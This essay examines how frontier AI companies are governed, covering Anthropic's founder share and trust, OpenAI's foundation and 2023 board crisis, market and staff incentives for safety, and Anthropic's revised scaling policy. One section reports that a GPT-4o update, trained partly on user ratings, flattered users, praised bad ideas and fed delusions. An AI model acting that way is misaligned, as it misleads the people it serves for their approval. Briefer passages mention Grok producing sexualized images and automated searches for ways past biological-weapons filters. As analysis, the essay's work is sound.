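Anthropic's founders won't lose control as their stake shrinks, because the company issued a single Class F share to an entity that its seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote however many other shares Anthropic sells. It gives no claim on profits, and it lapses if the entity has fewer than three founders for 90 days. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes.

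Founder control through multiple share classes is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4. These figures don't prove that founder control raises returns, because the companies investors most want to own may be the ones that can insist on it. But they suggest that investors will give up votes in exchange for growth.

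Founder control protects a company from shareholders who want faster profits, but the founders may want to move fast themselves. Mark Zuckerberg has voting control of Meta, and the company has still spent heavily on AI. Anthropic's founders also have a lot of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83, although each has pledged to give away 80% of them.

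### Who can overrule whom

The three best-known frontier companies have quite different legal forms.

| | Who chooses the directors | Who can check management on safety | What outside investors can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alphabet** | Shareholders | The board | Vote, sell or sue, though the founders have long held most of the votes |
| **OpenAI** | The OpenAI Foundation chooses all of them | The board, and a foundation committee that can halt a release | Withhold new money |
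| **Anthropic** | A trust chooses four and the general shareholder vote chooses three | The board | Withhold new money, or help end the trust if a large enough majority agrees |

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. Google DeepMind has a mission "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", but no separate body can enforce it. The directors of an ordinary corporation can still spend money on safety, since courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors can defend as good for the business in the long run. Their decision is harder to defend if they openly put the public ahead of shareholders. Alphabet's legal form gives the mission the least protection, but Alphabet also has the least need to please investors because it can pay for much of its AI from advertising profits.

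OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's directors, that could take investors' money but capped their profits. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of its shares. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an agreement with California's attorney general that lets the foundation appoint and remove every director of the corporation. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. According to Fried and Reiter, directors must ignore investors' interests entirely on safety and security.

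Normally, though, OpenAI's chief executive or a stand-in decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee would have to step in to block a release. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that under these conditions "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's wealth also rises and falls with the company's. OpenAI has made some exceptions to the overlap between the boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

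Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no claim on the company's profits. It has places for five trustees, who choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. A special share lets them elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus expressly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee who thought a new model was too dangerous could advise the directors, or replace some of them, but couldn't order anyone to hold it back. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the company to defer to its board on such a release.

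The trust also doesn't fully control its board majority. When it fills one of its four seats, or removes that seat's director without cause, the board's nominating committee can object and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on TechCrunch. The trust can therefore fill only three seats on its own authority, the same number as the founders. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story from October 2026. One of the trust's four seats was empty at the time, and under the company's charter before the listing, the chief executive broke any tie.

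Another limit, which Fried and Reiter described in May 2026, is that a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had chosen. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch", and Anthropic calls it a failsafe. A few weeks before the listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, concluded that the power was not in the charter and must be in the trust's own agreement, which was still private. Anthropic then filed the agreement with its prospectus.

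The founders' new share may have changed who can end the trust. If its votes count toward the required majority, everyone else together has at most 49.9%, so investors could not end the trust without the founders' votes.

On paper, going public reduced investors' say over Anthropic's board. The trust kept its right to elect four directors, but holders of voting preferred shares (the kind that venture capitalists usually buy) lost their right to elect one. Before the listing, they had elected Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The general vote now decides that seat, and the founders have a majority of that vote. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, hold shares without general voting rights, as do the seven suppliers and partners that bought shares privately alongside the public offering.

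Most of that power went to the founders. Mowshowitz expects them to run Anthropic indefinitely, since they can overrule the trust with the employees' support. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members in October were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organization; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. The trust should matter more once most of the founders have left, because its special share never expires. Anthropic's board will then also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, a traditional defense against hostile takeovers.

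### OpenAI's board against its staff

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors answered to no shareholder, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote on the decision.

Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to go. Four days after the dismissal, the company announced Altman's return, and all but one of the directors left the board. Some of the researchers best known for caring about safety eventually left OpenAI too and started competing companies.

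The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make the staff stay, and without them OpenAI would have had little left to govern. The staff's threat to leave depended on Microsoft, which had the money and computing power to let them continue the same work elsewhere. Without such an employer, they would have had to split up among OpenAI's rivals or start again with nothing. Microsoft had little power over the board without the staff, but together they prevailed without needing a vote.

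This resembles the selection argument, except that researchers, rather than investors, threatened to leave. Many staff also held equity that would have lost most of its value if the company had collapsed, which fits the Harvard Law Review's account of superstakeholders. But the staff may also have trusted Altman more than a board that had told them very little.

The crisis is weaker evidence about what happens when safety and profit conflict, because it isn't clear that they did. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, led to the dismissal. Fried and Reiter say safety was apparently at least part of the reason. If the review is right, nobody has yet seen how OpenAI's staff would respond if the board blocked a dangerous model and explained why.

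### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter draw a different lesson from the crisis. They argue that mission guardians, the people with the power to put a company's social mission ahead of its investors' wishes, can do too much as well as too little. The usual complaint is that guardians do too little, because investors, founders and staff wear them down. But in Fried and Reiter's view, guardians also answer to nobody and have no incentive that reliably leads them to serve the mission. In the worst case, which the paper calls "double trouble", guardians harm investors and also set back the mission.

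Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker with progressive politics. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to give independent directors the power to protect the brand's social mission and to choose their own successors. For about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

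Several American states sold their Unilever investments, an activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever ended up in court. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

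OpenAI is their other case of double trouble. In their view, its board nearly wiped out the investors and may also have made the company less safe by prompting its most cautious people to leave. They think OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the risk of another such crisis. Anthropic is less exposed because guardians who know that stockholders can remove them are less likely to overreach. But Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the kill switch also makes Anthropic's guardians more likely to do too little.

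All of this rests on three companies. Fried and Reiter looked for others and found none with the same sharp conflict. Bosch and Patagonia, for example, have owners with a mission but no outside investors, while at Hershey and Novo Nordisk the controlling charities want much the same as the other shareholders. Only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had guardians whom investors could not remove, and both had a crisis. Two cases are enough to show that such a crisis can happen but too few to show how often, particularly when one of the arrangements had lasted for twenty years. Any concessions the Ben & Jerry's directors won from Unilever during that time were private, so no study would count them.

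The harm is also hard to measure. Unilever's shares fell in January 2022 after its failed bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, so the ice cream dispute can't account for all the lost value. To judge whether OpenAI became less safe, we would need to know what it would have done under a different chief executive. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of these disputes. He and Reiter do not claim that guardians always fail, and they say they don't know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians.

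Their paper also contains a version of the selection argument. If only one or two companies have guardians, they write, "unguarded" companies will rush to take the profitable opportunities that the guarded ones give up. Even a perfect trust would then protect the public from only one company. Similarly, in Gan's model of three labs, one lab slowing down alone lowered the chance of catastrophe much less than all three slowing down together.

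### Does the structure predict the conduct?

Lévesque compares the practices of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether their legal forms affect what they do. All three say they want to benefit humanity, and all three have accepted that AI matters too much to leave to ordinary corporate incentives. Lévesque nevertheless concludes that they "ultimately converge towards for-profit goals" and settle any tension in favor of financial interest. This is because companies have to keep raising money to pay for ever more expensive systems, whatever is in their charters.

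If that is right, legal structure predicts very little. But all three companies are still at the frontier, so, as the selection argument implies, comparing them can't show what happens to a company whose structure made it give up too much to stay there. The three may be similar because legal forms have no effect, or because the companies where they had a large effect are no longer around to study.

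"Any tension" is also too strong. Anthropic gave up government business when it refused the Pentagon's terms, and a company that always chose money would have signed. But the refusal doesn't show that the trust caused it. Anthropic's leaders might have refused without one, and an ordinary corporation could have turned down the contract to protect its reputation.

### The case for these structures

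Even if a legal form rarely forces a company to make sacrifices, its defenders can value it for permitting them. Directors of a public benefit corporation have a legal defense if investors sue because safety cost them money. Anthropic's clearest use of this freedom was to put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, and a conventional board would struggle to justify giving away that much of its shareholders' property. But the gift does nothing to slow AI development, and the fund will have more to give away if Anthropic grows quickly.

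Amodei offered a longer list in October 2026, after Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, questioned whether Anthropic lived up to its principles. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei cited the delayed release of the company's Mythos model, unusually strict filters on biology and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin had pointed to $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei considered both ordinary business. Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's examples cost Anthropic a good deal, but suspects that in several cases the company had little choice for other reasons.

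Amodei also argued that a company can raise the whole industry's standards far more effectively if it is at the frontier, which makes staying there part of the mission. No voting rule can protect a mission from investors when pursuing the mission requires much of what investors want. Trustees who agree with Amodei would have their own reasons to approve the next round of fundraising and the next large order of chips, even with no investor pressing them.

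A stated public mission also gives outsiders a standard by which to criticize the company, but it does not by itself let them enforce that standard. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue such a company for failing to balance its duties, so the people its mission is supposed to protect cannot. The public has somewhat more protection with OpenAI, which began as a charity, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee its foundation.

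People also need information to notice a breach, and Aprill points out that these companies don't have to disclose much. With its listing, Anthropic published its agreements with the trust and the founders, so outsiders can now check who elects its directors. But it blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including the revenue targets that Google can attach to its funding, so outsiders can't tell how much of that money the company would lose if its directors decided to slow down.

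## Do customers, staff and share prices reward careful firms?

Even without a special legal form, a company can have selfish reasons to be careful. Its customers can stop buying, its employees can leave and its shareholders can sell. If they do this whenever a company cuts corners, reckless companies will lose ground to their competitors, so even a company that cares only about profit will be careful.

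There are reasons to expect markets to reward careful AI companies. Businesses will pay more for a model that doesn't invent facts or leak their data. Few people can build frontier models, and many of those who can are worried about the technology, so a company known for carelessness may lose them to a rival. Scandals can also drive away customers and bring lawsuits. Amodei relies on part of this argument when he says that rivals copy the safety practices that help Anthropic recruit.

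Concern for its reputation gives a company enough financial reason to run tests only if customers are likely enough to find out when it skips them. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a company can save $50 million by skipping some tests. If customers find out, it will lose $20 million of profit every year from then on. At a discount rate of 10%, those lost profits are worth $200 million today (20 divided by 0.1). If there is a 50% chance that customers will find out, the expected loss is $100 million, so the tests are worth doing. If the chance is only 20%, the expected loss is $40 million, and the company does better by skipping them.

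Competition makes getting caught more expensive, because customers can more easily leave for a rival. But it also lowers profits, so the company has less to lose. If competition cut the profit at stake from $20 million a year to $8 million, even a 50% chance of discovery would mean an expected loss of only $40 million, and the company would skip the tests.

The calculation also assumes that customers mind. If the tests would have protected somebody else, customers might learn all about it and keep buying.

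### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Financial economists have tried to measure how much a company's reputation suffers after it does something wrong. They start with the fall in its market value when the news breaks, then subtract fines, damages and other direct costs. The remainder is the reputational penalty, the value the company loses because others trust it less. For example, if a company's value falls by $100 million and it pays $95 million in fines and cleanup costs, the reputational penalty is $5 million.

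*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compared the share-price losses of companies that broke environmental laws with the fines they received. The sample was 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, and fines could be documented in 148 cases. The study measured losses over two days around the first press report. Share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties would explain, which suggests that the companies lost money mainly because of those penalties.

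Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. In more recent data, they found that share prices fell less and that there was again no significant reputational penalty on average.

Accounting fraud, by contrast, badly damages a firm's reputation with investors. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) broke down the value that companies lost after investors learned that their accounts were false. About two-thirds of the loss was reputational, more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. Most of the rest was the share price returning to where honest accounts would have put it.

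The fraud study's definition of reputation helps to explain the gap. A company loses reputation when investors, customers and suppliers change the terms on which they deal with it. Investors who have lost money to false accounts will want a higher return before they invest in the company again. But if a factory pollutes a river, its customers still get the same product, and the people downstream don't do business with it, so they have no terms to change.

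These penalties are calculated by subtraction, so they include anything else that investors learned from the news, such as that the managers were incompetent. A few companies could also have suffered badly even where the average penalty is close to zero. Still, the gap between the two kinds of wrongdoing is large. If it also exists in AI, share prices will deter companies from harming outsiders only about as much as the law does.

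Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts who was most vulnerable to 24 risks from AI and who was most responsible for dealing with them. The experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers, governments and other governing bodies. Of the two vulnerable groups, users can at least switch to another company.

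### When customers want lower standards

Competition can make matters worse if customers prefer a careless firm. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied vehicle emissions tests done by private garages in New York State. Drivers want their cars to pass, even though other people breathe the exhaust. The garages can't compete on the price of a test, but they can attract drivers by being lenient, and those drivers may come back for years of repairs.

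The study covers 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra rival turned about one in every hundred failures into a pass. The first rival had roughly three times that effect.

Busy areas might have had healthier cars or better mechanics, so the researchers checked whether competition itself was responsible. They looked at 442 facilities, run by organizations such as police departments and utilities, that tested only their own vehicles and so had no customers to lose. These facilities did not become more lenient when there were more testing facilities nearby. Competition also had almost no effect on results for cars from 2001 onwards, which a stricter rule had made harder to fake. It had little effect on results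 for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages.

New garages responded to nearby rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones. The new garages had few regular customers, and 40% closed within a year. This matters for AI because a newcomer struggling to catch up might lower standards for everyone, even if the leading companies would rather be careful.

Competition was only part of the problem. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. One more lenient result in every hundred is small by comparison, so removing a garage's nearest rival would not have made it honest.

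Credit ratings have a similar conflict of interest. A company that wants to borrow pays an agency to rate its bonds, and investors use the rating for free. The investors want accuracy, but the borrower wants a high rating because it makes borrowing cheaper. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, but a competitor, Fitch, grew from less than a tenth of the ratings in a typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

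Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries in which the rating agency Fitch grew at different rates. Where Fitch gained more market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted defaults less accurately. In one calculation, companies with a "junk" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with a good rating when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

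Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition may have made reputation less valuable. Defaults are rare and often come years after a rating, so an agency has to believe that honesty now will bring profits much later. A new rival reduces those future profits, as in the example of the skipped tests. In 2007, shortly before the financial crisis, an analyst reported that Standard & Poor's had said "reputation is more important than revenues". The agency may have meant it, but that doesn't guarantee accurate ratings when revenue arrives well before any damage to reputation.

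Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They found no relationship between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they accounted for hidden differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule out such differences. For instance, they found that accounting figures predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong, which suggests that those defaults weren't unusually hard to foresee. The emissions study is better evidence because it compares garages that had customers to lose with nearby facilities that had none.

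### When competition raises them

English hospitals show the opposite result. In 2006 the National Health Service let patients choose where to go for planned treatment. It paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment, so they couldn't compete on price. A public website eventually listed their death rates, infection rates and waiting times. Family doctors, who see how earlier patients fared, helped people choose.

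*Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) compared areas where patients had many hospitals within reach with areas where they had few. It measured quality by the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days, which averaged 13.82%. Heart attack patients don't choose their hospital, so a fall in their death rate would suggest that competition for other patients had improved the whole hospital. After the reform, the death rate fell about 0.31 percentage points a year faster for each standard deviation of additional competition (roughly the gap between an average area and a fairly competitive one). Over two years, that adds up to about six fewer deaths per thousand heart attack patients.

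Cooper and colleagues contrast this with an earlier reform in the 1990s, when English hospitals competed on price as well as quality. Two studies from that period linked more competition to more deaths from heart attacks. This may be because hospitals moved resources towards shortening waiting times, which buyers could easily see, and away from care that was harder for them to judge.

Later research suggests the success after 2006 was more limited. In *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018) used data up to 2011 and added stroke and hip fracture patients. They estimated that the reform cut deaths after hip fractures by about 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 3.5%, although the true effect could be close to zero. They found no significant effect for heart attacks or strokes overall.

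Hip fractures are also where one would most expect an effect, because the usual treatment is a hip replacement, and the same department, often with the same staff, performs the planned hip replacements for which hospitals compete. Microeconomic Insights' *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality* describes a more direct case. When heart bypass patients gained the right to choose their hospital, they paid more attention to quality of care, and fewer of them died.

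Competition therefore tends to improve what buyers can see and want. Drivers got more leniency because they could see it and wanted it. Hospital buyers in the 1990s presumably wanted fewer deaths, but they could see waiting times more clearly. The price also has to cover the cost of good care. Cooper and colleagues cite a California study in which more competition went with more deaths among patients on Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, possibly because Medicare paid hospitals too little for treating heart attacks.

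### Competition in the laboratory

All these studies are about organizations with customers. Psychologists and economists have also tested whether competition makes individuals behave worse, with mixed results. In one experiment, people were less willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they traded in a market than when they decided alone, but later experiments have made it unclear how to interpret that result.

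In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had many research teams design their own experiments to test whether competition affects moral behavior. They chose 50 of the 95 submitted designs, and 45 teams delivered a working experiment. Each experiment had one group that competed and one that did not. In January 2022, they randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments, about 400 to each. They had fixed the designs and analysis plans in advance, so nobody could quietly drop a disappointing result.

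On average, competition made behavior slightly less moral, by about 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.022 to 0.147). A randomly chosen competitor would have behaved worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. The half of the experiments that other teams had rated highest for quality showed no clear effect.

The results also varied between experiments by more than chance could explain. The standard deviation of the true effects was about twice the size of the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in roughly three designs out of ten. This fits the evidence from industry, where competition helps or harms depending on the rules of the market.

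In an article for The Conversation (2023), one team reported that the losers in its number-guessing experiment became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations, while the winners didn't change. The team had not planned this comparison and nobody had repeated it at the time, so the result may be a fluke. But it resembles the behavior of New York's new garages, and suggests that losing companies are the most likely to cut corners.

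These experiments provide little evidence for or against the structural explanation. People played online for small sums, and nobody went out of business for being honest. In a real market, careless firms can take customers from careful ones even if competition doesn't change anyone's morals.

### What AI buyers can see

Many people who buy AI want it to be safe, at least for themselves. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, draws on dozens of interviews with companies, investors and officials. Gertz and Kilcrease expect businesses to be more cautious buyers than consumers, because businesses have to satisfy regulators and may face lawsuits if an AI system disrupts their work. They think AI companies could compete to show that their models are reliable if businesses turn out to be the most profitable customers,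 as people in the industry expect.

There is some theoretical support for the idea that markets can reward careful firms. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) shows that a market with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by finding a niche. Selling to cautious businesses might be such a niche, but frontier AI has only a few very large firms.

But buyers have trouble telling which models are safe. Companies publish a model card with each new model, describing its abilities and safety test results. Gertz and Kilcrease point out that these cards lack a common format and seem to be written for technical specialists. A hospital choosing between two AI products would struggle to tell from the cards which is less likely to harm its patients. It might then buy something riskier than it wanted, or buy nothing.

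Businesses also seem to choose AI mainly based on what affects them. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers about how they bought AI. Security and cost had become more important to them relative to accuracy and reliability, partly because several models were now good enough for most tasks. A bank that asks about security usually wants to know that its own data is safe, and has much less reason to ask whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon.

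Consumers have even less reason to ask. Gertz and Kilcrease expect them to worry about the theft of their own data but not about whether a product makes cyberattacks in general more likely. Governments have more reason to care about catastrophes, since they would have to deal with the results, but they can also press companies to remove safeguards, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

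Some of the most dangerous models may have no outside customers. Companies already use their own models to help build the next ones, and they could keep their most capable systems private. Customers can't punish a company for taking risks with a model they have never used and may not know exists. This seriously weakens the argument that concern for reputation keeps companies careful, because the loss of control that company leaders fear could begin before a company releases anything.

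### A flattering chatbot and a flood of fake images

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, praised terrible ideas and encouraged some users' delusions. Users mocked it online, and within three days OpenAI began to withdraw the update without a regulator ordering it to.

OpenAI's own account of the episode, published that May, suggests that customers' ratings had helped cause the problem before their complaints got it fixed. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this had probably weakened the training that kept flattery in check. In trials before the release, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released it, which it later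 called the wrong decision.

Many users still liked GPT-4o's warmth after OpenAI withdrew the worst version of the model. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Some customers, like the drivers who wanted a pass, reward a product for telling them what they want to hear.

The Grok scandal harmed people who weren't customers. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, a company founded by Elon Musk, and is built into his social network, X. In the last days of 2025, X users began using Grok to alter photographs of people so that they appeared undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

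On January 9, 2026, xAI limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make the images, but the best customers still could. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California opened investigations. In mid-January, X announced it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

It's hard to find a commercial penalty. On January 6, with the scandal already in the news, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors, more than its target of $15 billion. A week later the Pentagon said it would bring Grok onto its networks. In February SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion.

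The scandal may still have hurt xAI's business. The investors had probably agreed to most of the terms before it began, and Musk controlled both companies in the merger, so the merger price was not an outsider's judgment. xAI had no publicly traded shares, so there was no two-day fall in share price to measure. Some advertisers or businesses may have stayed away without saying so. But xAI made its largest concession after governments had started to act, as one would expect from the studies of pollution.

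### Researchers who leave

Employees can see more than customers can, including unreleased models. They are also hard to replace. In June 2025 Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. If researchers with that much bargaining power insisted on safety, companies would have to take their demands seriously.

Researchers seem to prefer some employers to others. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to do the reverse. Anthropic's reputation for safety may be one reason, but the company was also growing fast, and its shares were likely to rise. Meta's pay offers suggest that its managers thought money would attract researchers too.

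The best-known resignation over safety had mixed results. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic, and OpenAI disbanded the team. But less than two weeks after his criticism, OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee, which can now halt a release. The company presented the committee as preparation for training its next model, so it's unclear how much Leike's departure influenced the decision to create it.

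Departing staff succeeded more clearly that month on a matter that affected them personally. OpenAI had asked people who left to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI dropped the requirement and released former employees from it. The change made it easier for later critics to speak, but it didn't slow the company's work.

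Resignations in 2026 had less visible effect. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, left OpenAI in February over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and the company went ahead with them. The following month, after employees and customers objected to OpenAI's new agreement with the Pentagon, the company added explicit limits on domestic surveillance. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned anyway because she thought the company had moved too fast, and the agreement stayed in place. Pressure from current employees seems to have achieved more here than Kalinowski's resignation did, although customers had objected too, so the change can't be credited to staff alone.

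Employees don't always use their power to slow their company down. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used theirs to bring back the chief executive the board had dismissed. A worried researcher who leaves gives up any influence over the company's next decision, and may be replaced by someone less worried.

Resignations put pressure on a company only while it needs the people who resign. The closer frontier companies get to automating their own research, the less they will lose when a researcher resigns.

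## What happened to safety promises when rivals did not match them?

Customers and staff may not keep a company careful, so it can try to bind itself by publicly promising to stop work if its models become too dangerous. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023. It dropped the promise to stop in February 2026, arguing that a company that stopped alone could fall behind less careful rivals without making the world safer.

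Competition alone does not seem to explain why Anthropic weakened its promise. It was only one of four reasons the company gave, and no rival had yet forced the company to choose between stopping and keeping its competitive position.

### How the promise worked

Most safety frameworks rest on conditional promises. A company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon, and the safeguards such a model would need. It tests its models as it develops them. If a model reaches that capability before the safeguards are ready, the company promises to stop work until they are.

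A promise to pause when a model crosses a threshold is easy to make because the company doesn't have to give anything up until then. By that point, rivals are probably close to the same threshold, so a pause would hurt the company most. Outsiders may not learn until then whether the company meant its promise.

Anthropic's version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The company described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher ones mostly undefined. It promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels", as quoted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI.

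A footnote in Anthropic's policy made an exception to its pause commitment. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it in the policy's second version to let itself lower its own safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then also press the US government to act. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the many people who thought the pause commitment was binding.

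Anthropic loosened the policy in smaller ways too. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also disclosed then that it had finished one round three days late and had left some basic techniques out of its tests. In May 2025 it decided that level 3 security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and it began applying level 3 the same month. It explained that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which theft by a few employees would hardly affect. That reason has nothing to do with rivals, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic was correcting the standard or making it easier to meet.

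### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep its level 3 protections against biological weapons. It used to commit to security strong enough to stop state hackers from stealing a model, but now recommends this to the industry instead.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes what the company will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. The last row of the table below is not in the appendix but follows from what the appendix leaves out. "Highly capable" means roughly that a model can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

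| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed those rivals' safeguards, and to delay until it can |
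| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the situation Anthropic says it fears. The company clarified in April 2026 that it may still pause whenever it sees fit, and under its current policy it would "strongly consider" doing so. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were careless. It now begins with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them only if it has a clear lead or its rivals do the same.

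The second row would fit a stag hunt, but Anthropic would need "strong evidence" about all its rivals, and companies keep much of the relevant information private.

To make up for the lost pause commitment, Anthropic promised more openness. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any report that justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it chooses and is free to change, and grades its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says it met one goal almost three months early, in October 2026, by building an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters. The system was meant to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them.

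Competition also limits this openness. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers couldn't check most of the evidence behind them.

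### Four reasons for the change

When it released version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) attributed the changes to ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the need for safeguards that one company could not provide alone. In the policy itself, it put most weight on competition.

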